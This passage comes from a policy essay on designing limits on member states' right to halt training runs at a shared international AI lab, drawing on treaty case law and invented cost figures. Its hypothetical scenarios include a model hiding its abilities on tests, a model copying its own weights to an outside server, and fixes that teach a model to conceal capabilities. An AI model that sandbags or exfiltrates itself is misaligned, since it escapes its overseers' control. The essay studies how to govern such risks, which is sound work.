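The freeze still costs honest members money. If each idle day costs the national laboratory $2 million, a 14-day freeze costs $28 million. Adding the member's $4.2 million share of the halt brings the total to $32.2 million. A 1% chance of losing $3 billion is an expected loss of $30 million, so the total is just enough to make the small member ignore that risk.

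The lab could reduce this cost by lifting the freeze as soon as the review panel found that the evidence supported the concern. If the panel reported on day 6, the honest member would pay $12 million for the freeze and $4.2 million for the halt, and would still have good reason to order the halt. Its government might keep the national run paused if that run could pose the same danger.

A dishonest member would try to time its halt for when its own laboratory had no run under way. If there is no current run, the freeze should therefore apply to the laboratory's next comparable one. The charter would have to define a comparable run in advance, perhaps as one that uses more than a tenth of the shared run's computing power. A laboratory could still use the pause to test finished models or prepare data, so the freeze would never match the halt exactly.

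Enforcement is the harder part. Inspectors would need access to national data centres, which governments would be reluctant to give. Some governments also have no legal power to stop a private company's training, and they would have to pass laws granting it before they joined. A state could also ask an ally with no laboratory to order the halt, and a state that only wanted a new data centre on its territory might have no training to freeze. The lab would still need the bond for those cases.

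## Can the law on abuse of rights police halts?

Judges who decide whether a halting member loses its bond need a definition of abuse and a way to recognise it. International law offers a rough version of both. International courts compare what a state did with the purpose it stated, which can expose a pretext without proof of what a minister was thinking. But cases take years, both states must accept the court's authority, and the winner often gets little. A shared lab would therefore need its own clause and its own judges.

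### Good faith and abuse of rights

Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. If the lab's charter were a treaty, that duty would cover halts even if the charter never mentioned good faith. In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, his opinion as a judge of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), Keith (2008) explains that good faith requires a state to use a legal power for the purpose for which it was given and to ignore irrelevant considerations.

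Abuse of rights is a closely related idea. A state can abuse a right by using it for the wrong purpose, or by harming others far out of proportion to the interest it is protecting. A member that halts the shared run to help its national laboratory uses its right for the wrong purpose. A member that insists on 14 idle days over a fault engineers could fix in an hour does disproportionate harm. The lab should end that second halt early, but let the member keep its bond because its fear may be sincere.

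Lawyers dispute whether abuse of rights is an independent rule. Some consider it a general principle that binds every state. Others think it adds nothing to good faith and a careful reading of the treaty. On their view, misusing a right is lawful unless the treaty limits that right, in which case it is an ordinary breach. A government accused of misusing an unlimited halt right would argue that its halt was lawful for this reason.

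The Law of the Sea Convention avoids this dispute with an express clause. Article 300 requires states to exercise their rights "in a manner which would not constitute an abuse of right". A United Nations record of the negotiations shows that delegates accepted the clause by consensus, along with two others, so governments may be willing to sign such a ban. But Article 300 doesn't define abuse or attach a penalty to it. In the *Louisa* case (2013), the convention's tribunal held that a state can't rely on Article 300 alone and has to identify a right under the convention that the other state abused.

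### Conditions on a vote

The United Nations Charter opens membership to any peace-loving state that accepts its obligations and is able and willing to carry them out. In 1947 the Soviet Union argued that five former enemy states should be admitted together. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether a member that agrees an applicant qualifies may still make its vote depend on the admission of others.

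In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), an advisory opinion, the ICJ held by nine votes to six that members voting on a state's admission could not add to the Charter's conditions, because the list was complete. They could consider any factor that they could reasonably and in good faith connect with those conditions. But the ICJ examined only what members said about their votes, observing that the reasons in a voter's mind are "obviously subject to no control".

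By that standard, a member of a shared lab would break the rules if it offered to lift its halt in exchange for a data centre, but not if it wanted the data centre and kept quiet about it. The opinion also relied on the Charter's closed list of conditions, so the lab's charter would need a closed list of grounds for a halt.

A state can often find a permitted reason for what it wants to do. Later in 1948, Soviet and Ukrainian delegates questioned whether Ceylon was really independent, and the Soviet Union vetoed its application to join the UN. Nobody can be certain whether the doubt was sincere. Ceylon joined in December 1955, when the UN admitted 16 states together after the kind of package deal the ICJ had advised against.

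### A refusal without reasons

Bernard Borrel, a French judge working in Djibouti, died there in 1995. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for its investigation file on his death. Under a 1986 treaty, either state could refuse a request if it considered that complying was likely to harm its security or other essential interests, but it had to give reasons. In June 2005 the French ambassador replied only that France was not in a position to comply.

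The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008) held that even such a broad power is subject to good faith. France's reasons therefore had to be among those the treaty allowed, and they were, because a French investigating judge had written that the file contained intelligence documents. But France had broken its duty to give Djibouti those reasons, and citing the relevant treaty article would not have been enough to meet it. A brief explanation lets a state show its good faith and may help the other side change its request.

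The ICJ checked France's good faith only lightly. It never saw the file, and it accepted France's explanation that sensitive information appeared throughout it. Keith agreed with the outcome but thought France had misused its power. The file had 35 volumes, and only 25 documents, about 50 pages in all, were sensitive. The investigating judge had not explained why she couldn't withhold those pages and send the rest, although the defence minister did not oppose a partial handover.

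Keith didn't have to decide how sensitive the documents were before asking this. Judges reviewing a halt could similarly ask whether a narrower order, such as disconnecting the model from a network, would have dealt with the danger, without deciding how serious the danger was.

### Whales and shrimp

The main whaling treaty lets governments permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception for an Antarctic programme that began in 2005, during a moratorium on commercial whaling. Australia argued that the programme was not really for science.

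In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated research goals. The court looked to Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits. It did not rule on the scientific merit of the goals or on what individual officials wanted.

The programme was poorly suited to its goals. Japan planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, partly to study competition between the species. It caught no humpbacks and few fin whales, yet never revised its goals or targets. It also gave little attention to non-lethal methods. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's goals.

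The ICJ ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. It did not find that Japan had acted in bad faith, and saw no need to decide whether the programme had features of commercial whaling. This case is the most useful one for a shared lab because the judges could reject the stated purpose without having to determine the real one.

*US–Shrimp* (1998) concerned a suspect response to a real danger. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles as American boats had to. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation. But trade law forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination in the use of exceptions for aims such as conservation. The Appellate Body described this limit as an expression of the principle of good faith, and the doctrine of abuse of rights as one application of that principle.

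The United States refused shrimp from countries that lacked the right certificate, even if the boat that caught it had used the approved turtle-saving device. That suggested it cared more about changing other countries' laws than about how a particular boat had fished. It had also negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and had given some countries three years to adapt and others about four months. It gave the countries it turned down no formal reasons and no way to appeal.

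### Five signs of a pretext

These cases suggest several things to look for when a member halts a run. Poor fit has the best support, since it decided the whaling case. The 1948 opinion and *US–Shrimp* both concerned demands that went beyond the permitted purpose. Japan's failure to try other methods resembles a member refusing tests. The comparison with a member's conduct at home comes mainly from the health cases, such as Australia's ban on Canadian salmon. Timing has the weakest support, because the timing of a state's action did not decide any of the four cases.

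| Sign | How it might appear in a halt | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit between danger and order | The member stops the whole run over one faulty tool that engineers could switch off. | It fears that the fault has spread. |
| Similar risks tolerated at home | Its national laboratory kept training after the same test result. | The shared model is more capable. |
| Timing | It waits until a halt would cost the lab more. | Its ministers took a week to agree. |
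| Demands unrelated to safety | It links the restart to a new data centre. | A diplomat raised two separate matters at one meeting. |
| Refusal of tests | It opposes a test that could clear the model. | The test would be dangerous or expose a secret source. |

Every sign has an innocent explanation, so one alone proves little. Suppose each sign appears in 60% of pretextual halts and 20% of honest ones, independently of the others. The next table shows what would happen if judges counted the signs and took a $140 million bond when the count was high enough.

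| Signs needed for a finding of abuse | Pretexts caught | Honest halts condemned | Average charge for a pretext | Average charge for an honest halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 26% | $128 million | $37 million |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 6% | $96 million | $8 million |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.7% | $47 million | $1 million |

In the earlier examples, a halt on a pretext was worth $50 million to the small member, and an honest halt over a 1% chance of disaster was worth about $26 million. Requiring three signs would deter only the pretext. Requiring two would also deter the honest halt, and requiring four would leave the pretext slightly profitable.

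Judges shouldn't decide by counting signs, because a blatant demand for money is worse than a suspicious date. Governments would also read the list and avoid leaving the signs that are easiest to hide, for example by not putting demands in writing. Poor fit is harder to hide, since much of it shows in the order itself and the lab's logs.

### One halt with two motives

Suppose that on 1 March a test suggests the shared model is hiding some of its abilities. The small member's safety agency recommends a halt that day. Its industry ministry supports it because the national laboratory will finish a competing model in three weeks. The minister signs the order on 8 March, just after the shared lab has rented extra chips.

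On day 3 of the halt, engineers find a fault in the test. The review panel offers to run a corrected version within a day. The member objects, asks for a review of the whole training plan instead, and keeps the run halted until the other members end the halt on day 7.

The first three days of the halt look legitimate because the safety agency wanted one for its own reasons, whatever the ministry hoped for. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of officials with mixed motives, but it required the goals of a research programme to justify the whole programme by themselves. By the same test, the danger alone has to justify every day of the halt.

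The last four days are much harder to defend. The original evidence had collapsed, the new request didn't fit the stated danger, and the member opposed the test that could have settled the matter. The week's wait before the halt is another sign of abuse, although slow ministers might explain it. If the member had no better explanation, the judges could reasonably find that it had abused its right by prolonging a halt it had begun honestly.

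They could then charge the member the $40 million those four days cost instead of $70 million for the whole week. With a 68% chance of a finding, it would expect to lose about $27 million. If two weeks' delay is worth $50 million to the member, four days are worth about $14 million, so the smaller penalty would still deter it from prolonging the halt.

This approach lets some bad motives go unpunished. If the tests had confirmed the danger, the member would have paid nothing, even if its industry ministry was pleased by the halt. That seems acceptable, because the lab would have wanted the halt anyway.

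### Why general law would not be enough

Courts are reluctant to find that a state acted in bad faith. In 1926 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that judges can't presume the misuse of a right and that the accusing state must prove it. The accuser may be unable to get the documents it needs from the other government. In the whaling case, the ICJ avoided this problem by testing whether the whaling fit its stated purpose, but it could do so only because the treaty named a purpose that could be tested.

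The courts are also slow. *Whaling in the Antarctic* took three years and ten months from Australia's application to the judgment. A late judgment could still support a penalty, but a government that gains from delaying the lab now may not worry much about a case its successors will have to answer.

Jurisdiction may be an even greater obstacle. As the International Court of Justice's *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008) explains, Djibouti filed its case against France in January 2006 without any prior agreement that the ICJ could hear it. The court couldn't act until France consented that summer, and it later refused to consider French arrest warrants because France's consent didn't cover them. States can also withdraw their consent to future cases. In 2015, the year after it lost a case over its Antarctic whaling, Japan stopped accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction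 over disputes about marine life.

Even a clear win may change little. Djibouti won only a finding that France should have given reasons, and France could still keep the file. In the whaling case, the ICJ went further and ordered Japan to revoke its permits (Koh 2014, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic*). Japan began a smaller Antarctic programme the following year, then left the whaling treaty in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. After *US–Shrimp*, the United States kept its ban but applied it more flexibly, and the Appellate Body accepted the new version in 2001. The result was reasonable for protecting turtles, but like other WTO remedies, it did not compensate for past losses.

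### A clause for the charter

A short clause could fill most of these gaps:

1. A member may order or continue a halt only to protect people from a danger arising from the lab's models or training runs.
2. A member abuses this right if it orders, delays or prolongs a halt in a way that it would not have done for that purpose alone. An honest mistake is not an abuse.
3. The judges shall consider how well the order fits the stated danger, how the member treats similar risks at home, when it acted, whether it made unrelated demands, and whether it obstructed tests. No single sign proves abuse.
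4. If several signs are present, the member must explain them. The judges may draw conclusions from its silence, but not from its refusal to reveal a secret source.
5. Every member accepts the judges' authority when it joins. They shall rule within 60 days of the end of the halt and may take all or part of the member's bond. A pending case neither blocks a halt nor extends one.

The clause's first two paragraphs would make the dispute over abuse of rights largely irrelevant, because a halt for another purpose would breach the charter itself. Unlike Article 300, the clause also specifies what evidence judges should consider and what they can do about an abuse. Under the fourth paragraph, the accusers must first establish suspicious facts, and the member must then explain them, since it alone might understand them.

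The deadline and the advance consent would be the biggest improvements on general law. But a member that expected to lose could still try to leave the lab, as Japan left the whaling treaty. The charter should therefore keep the judges' authority over any halt ordered before a member leaves, and the bank should hold that member's bond until the judges rule.

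## How do the designs perform when combined?

Used together, the limits mean that a member of the nine-member lab would lose more than it gains from a typical pretextual halt. They also remove most of what an honest small member gains by halting over a 1% chance of disaster, so it would ignore weaker warnings. Under a leaner procedure with only a lapse, written reasons and technical review, it would still act on those warnings, but members would also still gain from pretextual halts.

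### The five limits side by side

In the table, "data" means researchers measured how people behaved under a similar limit. "Analogy" means a case or rule from another institution gives some support for the entry, and "reasoning" means the only support is an argument or an invented example.

| Limit | Speed of the first stop | Deterrence of pretexts | Risk of missed stops | Fairness between large and small members | Ease of gaming |
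|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse without a confirming vote | No delay (analogy) | Shortens long pretexts but not brief ones (reasoning) | Moderate, because some true alarms lapse (reasoning) | Favours members with reliable allies (reasoning) | Easy, unless repeat halts need new evidence (analogy) |
| Written justification | No delay if the full statement comes later (analogy) | Weak, unless reasons are specific and a reader can act on them (analogy) | Low (reasoning) | Harder for members with few experts (analogy) | Easy with vague reasons (analogy) |
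| Independent technical review | No delay if it follows the stop (analogy) | Catches false facts, seldom motives (analogy) | Lower than without it, if voters listen (reasoning) | Helps members with few experts (reasoning) | Moderate, because members can lobby experts or withhold evidence (analogy) |
| Halt budget | No delay until the budget runs out, then no stop at all (reasoning) | Members save halts for what matters to them, honest or not (data) | High (reasoning) | Equal numbers, but large members can borrow their allies' halts (reasoning) | Easy, by taking turns (analogy) |
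| Cost for the halting member | No delay if a bank already holds the money (reasoning) | Mixed (data) | High if honest mistakes cost money (data) | A uniform charge hits small stakes hardest (reasoning) | Moderate, because a state can refuse to pay (analogy) |

Only three of the 25 entries are based on data, and none of the data come from a shared lab. The three sources are students' saved votes, Florida's malpractice lawsuits and Israeli day-care centres.

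None of the limits has to delay the first stop if every check comes after it. A strict halt budget risks the most missed stops, so the procedure below replaces it with the rule that makes a member's next halt easier to cancel after several of their halts have been rejected.

### One procedure from start to finish

This timeline is an analysis, not an existing proposal. The closest proposal is Hastings-Woodhouse's set of rules for a US government project, which limits pauses by employees rather than by states.

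| Time | Who decides | What happens | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | All nine members | They deposit bonds, clear the experts to read secrets and agree on tests for common alarms. | The run doesn't start. |
| Hour 0 | The halting member | The chips stop on a signed order of a few lines. The member's national laboratory pauses comparable training. | Training continues. |
| Hour 1 | The lab's engineers | They confirm that every part of the run has stopped, and save the logs. | The lab cuts the site's outside connections. |
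| Hour 12 | The other eight members | Seven can cancel a frivolous or abusive halt. Fewer are enough if the member has had several halts rejected. | The halt continues. |
| Hour 24 | The halting member | It files its one-page justification. | The halt ends, unless another member extends the deadline by a day. |
| End of day 3 | Cleared reviewers | They accept or reject any secret evidence. | A halt that depends on secrets ends. |
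| Day 6 | The review panel | It reports on the evidence and can postpone the vote once. | The members vote without a report. |
| Day 7, or day 13 if postponed | The other eight members | Three can confirm the halt for another 14 days. If the panel supports the halt, it takes six to end it. | The halt ends by day 14, unless the panel supports it. |
| Within 60 days of the halt's end | Independent judges | They decide whether the member abused its right, and can take its bond. | The member keeps its bond. |

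If nobody acts, the halt continues at hour 12 but usually ends on day 7. Perez describes a simpler rule used on British railways in 1898, under which a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no further signal had to assume danger. A shared lab can't treat every silence as a sign of danger, because a liar would gain from it.

### Six cases

Suppose the logs show the model copying its own weights to an outside server. The small member halts the run, nobody tries to cancel the halt, and the other eight all vote to extend it. Stopping the chips may still not stop everything. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an AI agent, from the model to the power supply, and an agent halted at one may keep running at another. The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped, so the timeline gives engineers that job.

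A careless stop can also remove a safeguard. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive that was supplying air to the brakes of a parked oil train. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Similarly, a lab that cuts power to a data centre might lose the monitoring that keeps an agent contained.

Members may stop voting to extend a halt before the repair is finished. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020 without setting an end date, and let the aircraft fly again only after the required repairs. With 14-day extensions, a halt that long would need more than 40 votes. Even if each vote had a 99% chance of passing, the chance of all of them passing would be only about 65%. A large majority, say seven of the eight members, should therefore be able to extend a halt until the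 panel has verified a repair.

In an ambiguous case, a test suggests that the model is hiding some of its abilities, but engineers can't reproduce the result. The panel reports on day 6 that it can't yet tell and postpones the vote. On day 13 the members decide whether to keep investigating. The halt may well end before anyone understands the result.

The deadline could also encourage a superficial fix. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behaviour can reinforce it and lead to deception. Engineers who trained the model to pass the test by day 12 might only teach it to hide its abilities better. The panel should therefore repeat its tests on the copy saved at hour zero.

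If a member's only evidence of a danger is secret, the cleared reviewers decide by the end of day 3 whether the member's halt goes to the usual vote. If the member withholds the evidence from them to protect a source, training resumes despite the danger. The member's last resort is to privately persuade two allies to join it, because any three members can jointly halt the run without new facts.

Next, suppose the small member halts the run on a pretext to gain two weeks for its own laboratory, which would be worth $50 million to it. In the earlier voting examples, the other members would cancel half of such halts within 12 hours and end 87% of the rest on day 7. The run would stand idle for 4.7 days on average, and the small member would gain about $17 million. If the judges detected 68% of pretexts and charged the member for the idle time in those cases, it would pay about $32 million on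 average.

That charge is too low if a short halt causes a long delay. Suppose the lab loses its rented chips because of a seven-day halt, and the run is set back five weeks, a delay worth $125 million to the member that called the halt. Allowing for the chance that the halt is cancelled on the first day, the member would gain about $63 million on average and pay about $26 million. If the judges took the whole $140 million bond whenever they found abuse, the member would pay about $96 million on average. The judges should therefore consider the whole delay, not just the idle days.

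Two allied members who take turns ordering halts are harder to stop than one. When the small member's halt ends on day 7, its ally orders another over a different concern, which avoids the bar on old evidence. The ally also votes on whether to cancel the small member's halt. If it always refuses, the other seven must all agree to cancel, and the chance that a halt ordered on a pretext lasts beyond the first 12 hours rises from 50% to 79%. If the ally couldn't vote and six of the other seven could cancel, that chance would fall to 42%.

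But the charter would have to define an ally. It could exclude any member whose own halt the others had rejected in the past month, although that wouldn't affect the pair's first halt. The judges could hear both cases together, but they might never find proof of a deal between the two governments. A third partner would make this worse, because any three members can halt the run on old facts. The three could keep the lab closed until the judges ruled, so the judges should be able to suspend that power while they investigate.

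Finally, suppose the danger is real but six of the other eight members want to finish the run anyway. They can't cancel the halt on the first day, so the panel gets almost a week to test the model. But the halt ends on day 7 whatever the panel reports. Without the panel's support, the halt needs three votes and can get only two. Even with the panel's support, six votes are enough to end it.

Requiring seven votes to overrule a panel that supports the halt would protect it in this case, but would also let a few more pretextual halts stand. No voting rule would protect it against all eight. The halting member would need physical control, such as the kill switches in Forethought's plan, and none of these limits would apply if it abused that control.

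### How the limits interfere

Each limit may be tolerable on its own, but the costs to an honest member add up. A halt over a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster saves the small member $30 million on average. The member pays $4 million for its share of 14 idle days and $12 million for pausing its national laboratory until the panel reports. The risk that judges wrongly take its bond costs it another $8 million on average, leaving a net benefit of only $6 million.

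A strict halt budget would remove even that. In the earlier example, using the year's last halt on 1 July meant giving up protection worth about $10 million. The total cost would then be about $34 million, and the small member would stay silent.

Members with even smaller stakes may not need a budget to deter them from abusive halts. A member with a 1% stake and a national laboratory of the same size would save only $10 million by halting, less than the cost of pausing that laboratory. A member with a 20% stake would save $200 million.

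A small member that is worried about a run could give its evidence to the review panel, which could halt the run in the panel's own name. The member would then not have to post a bond or pause its own work at home. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar route for employees, who could object through a surrogate who conceals their identity. Going through the panel would take some hours, so it would suit weak warnings better than emergencies.

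Secrecy weakens both written reasons and the later review for abuse. The judges can't count a refusal to reveal a secret source as a sign of bad faith, so they have four signs to look for instead of five. If they still required three signs, they would catch 48% of pretexts instead of 68%. A liar who claimed a secret source could stop the run for three days, gain about $11 million and expect to pay about $14 million, so a slightly larger gain would make the lie profitable.

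If halts lapse, a member can call one after another unless the charter bars repeat halts based on old evidence. But that rule can keep an honest member from renewing a justified halt, because it needs new evidence and the engineers who could help find it have gone back to training the model. The panel should therefore keep testing the saved copy after the run resumes.

### A leaner version

A lab could use only the lapse, written reasons and technical review, without the 12-hour vote, the bond or the pause at home. The next table uses the same invented figures to compare this version with the full procedure and with a version that adds back only the bond.

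| Measure | Full procedure | Lapse, reasons and review | Those three and a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of disaster at which the small member halts | 0.81% | 0.14% | 0.41% |
| Justified halts that the others allow to continue | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Average idle time from a pretext | 4.7 days | 8.8 days | 8.8 days |
| Small member's average result from a pretext | Loses at least $24 million | Gains about $32 million | Loses about $29 million |

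The choice between the lean version and the full procedure depends on how often members lie. Suppose only the small member notices a 0.5% chance of the disaster. The expected damage is $500 million, so a two-week halt would benefit the whole lab by about $360 million. The small member would order that halt under the lean version but not under the full procedure. Under the lean version, each pretext costs about $88 million. On these figures, the full procedure is better only if it deters more than about four pretexts for every justified halt of this kind that it prevents.

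Adding only the bond would deter the typical pretext, and the small member would still halt over the 0.5% warning. But this version depends heavily on the judges, because it has no quick vote or pause at home to make up for their mistakes.

### Objections to layers and limits

A similar debate concerns vetoes over military uses of AI research. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose committees that could block such uses, subject to limits including predefined risks, written reasons, appeals and a yearly review. They accept that a hostile government might capture a committee and suppress legitimate research, but argue that having no veto would be worse. Their safeguards against capture would help less in a shared lab, where a hostile government would already hold the halt right.

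Their own model suggests a drawback of adding layers. It divides responsibility equally among n actors and assumes that each additional actor has a 95% chance of coordinating with the others. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

0.95^(n − 1) / n,

or 30% with three actors and 13% with six. These are assumptions, not measurements, but the worry is plausible. Members might rely on the panel to catch a lie, while the panel left it to the judges. Giving each step one decision-maker and a clear default should reduce that risk.

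Forethought raises the related worry that bureaucracy could make any international project fall behind competitors, or handle AI so incompetently that people lose control of it. That is a reason to prefer the lean version if both versions deter pretexts about equally well.

Others would object to any limit on halts because stops may already be too rare. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites many experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and it proposes holding back superintelligence for decades if necessary. Someone who agrees would see little sense in letting a halt expire.

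Perez's figures support giving people a halt right more than they support leaving it unlimited. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, people lacked the legal authority or technical capacity, not the courage to risk a penalty. An unlimited right would also let any of the nine governments close the lab permanently. The others could leave and train models where nobody had a halt right.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Unlimited halts therefore make more sense if governments can enforce a worldwide ban on training outside the lab. Without such a ban, halts may only move the danger elsewhere.

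The opposite objection is that no member should be able to halt a run alone. Sahoo and colleagues consider a one-person veto dangerous, and in their example a university committee needs five of eight votes and has 30 days to deliberate. The harm from a halt can also continue after it ends. After the American moratorium on deepwater drilling, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and, according to a study that Perez cites, permits fell by about 71%.

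A committee can safely take 30 days to decide whether to transfer research, because the transfer waits for its decision, but a dangerous training run would continue while the committee decided whether to halt it. Even a fast vote can block necessary halts, as in the earlier example, where requiring approval from five of the other eight members blocked 64% of them.

A member's rivalry with the lab doesn't show that the member's warning is false, either. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, at a time when a Chinese state company was developing a competing aircraft. European regulators followed the next day and the United States the day after.

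Train alarms are a better argument for replacing the halt with a request. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may continue to a safer place. But pausing a training run is usually less dangerous than stopping a train in a tunnel, so the lab has less reason to wait before halting.

A request also needs a quick answer. When passengers in a smoke-filled carriage at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm in 2013 and saw little or no response, about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A government that got no answer might cut the power to a data centre on its territory, with no written reasons, deadline or review. Requests would be safer in a lab whose automatic alarms reliably stopped fast-moving dangers, because the remaining concerns could probably wait a few hours for a vote.
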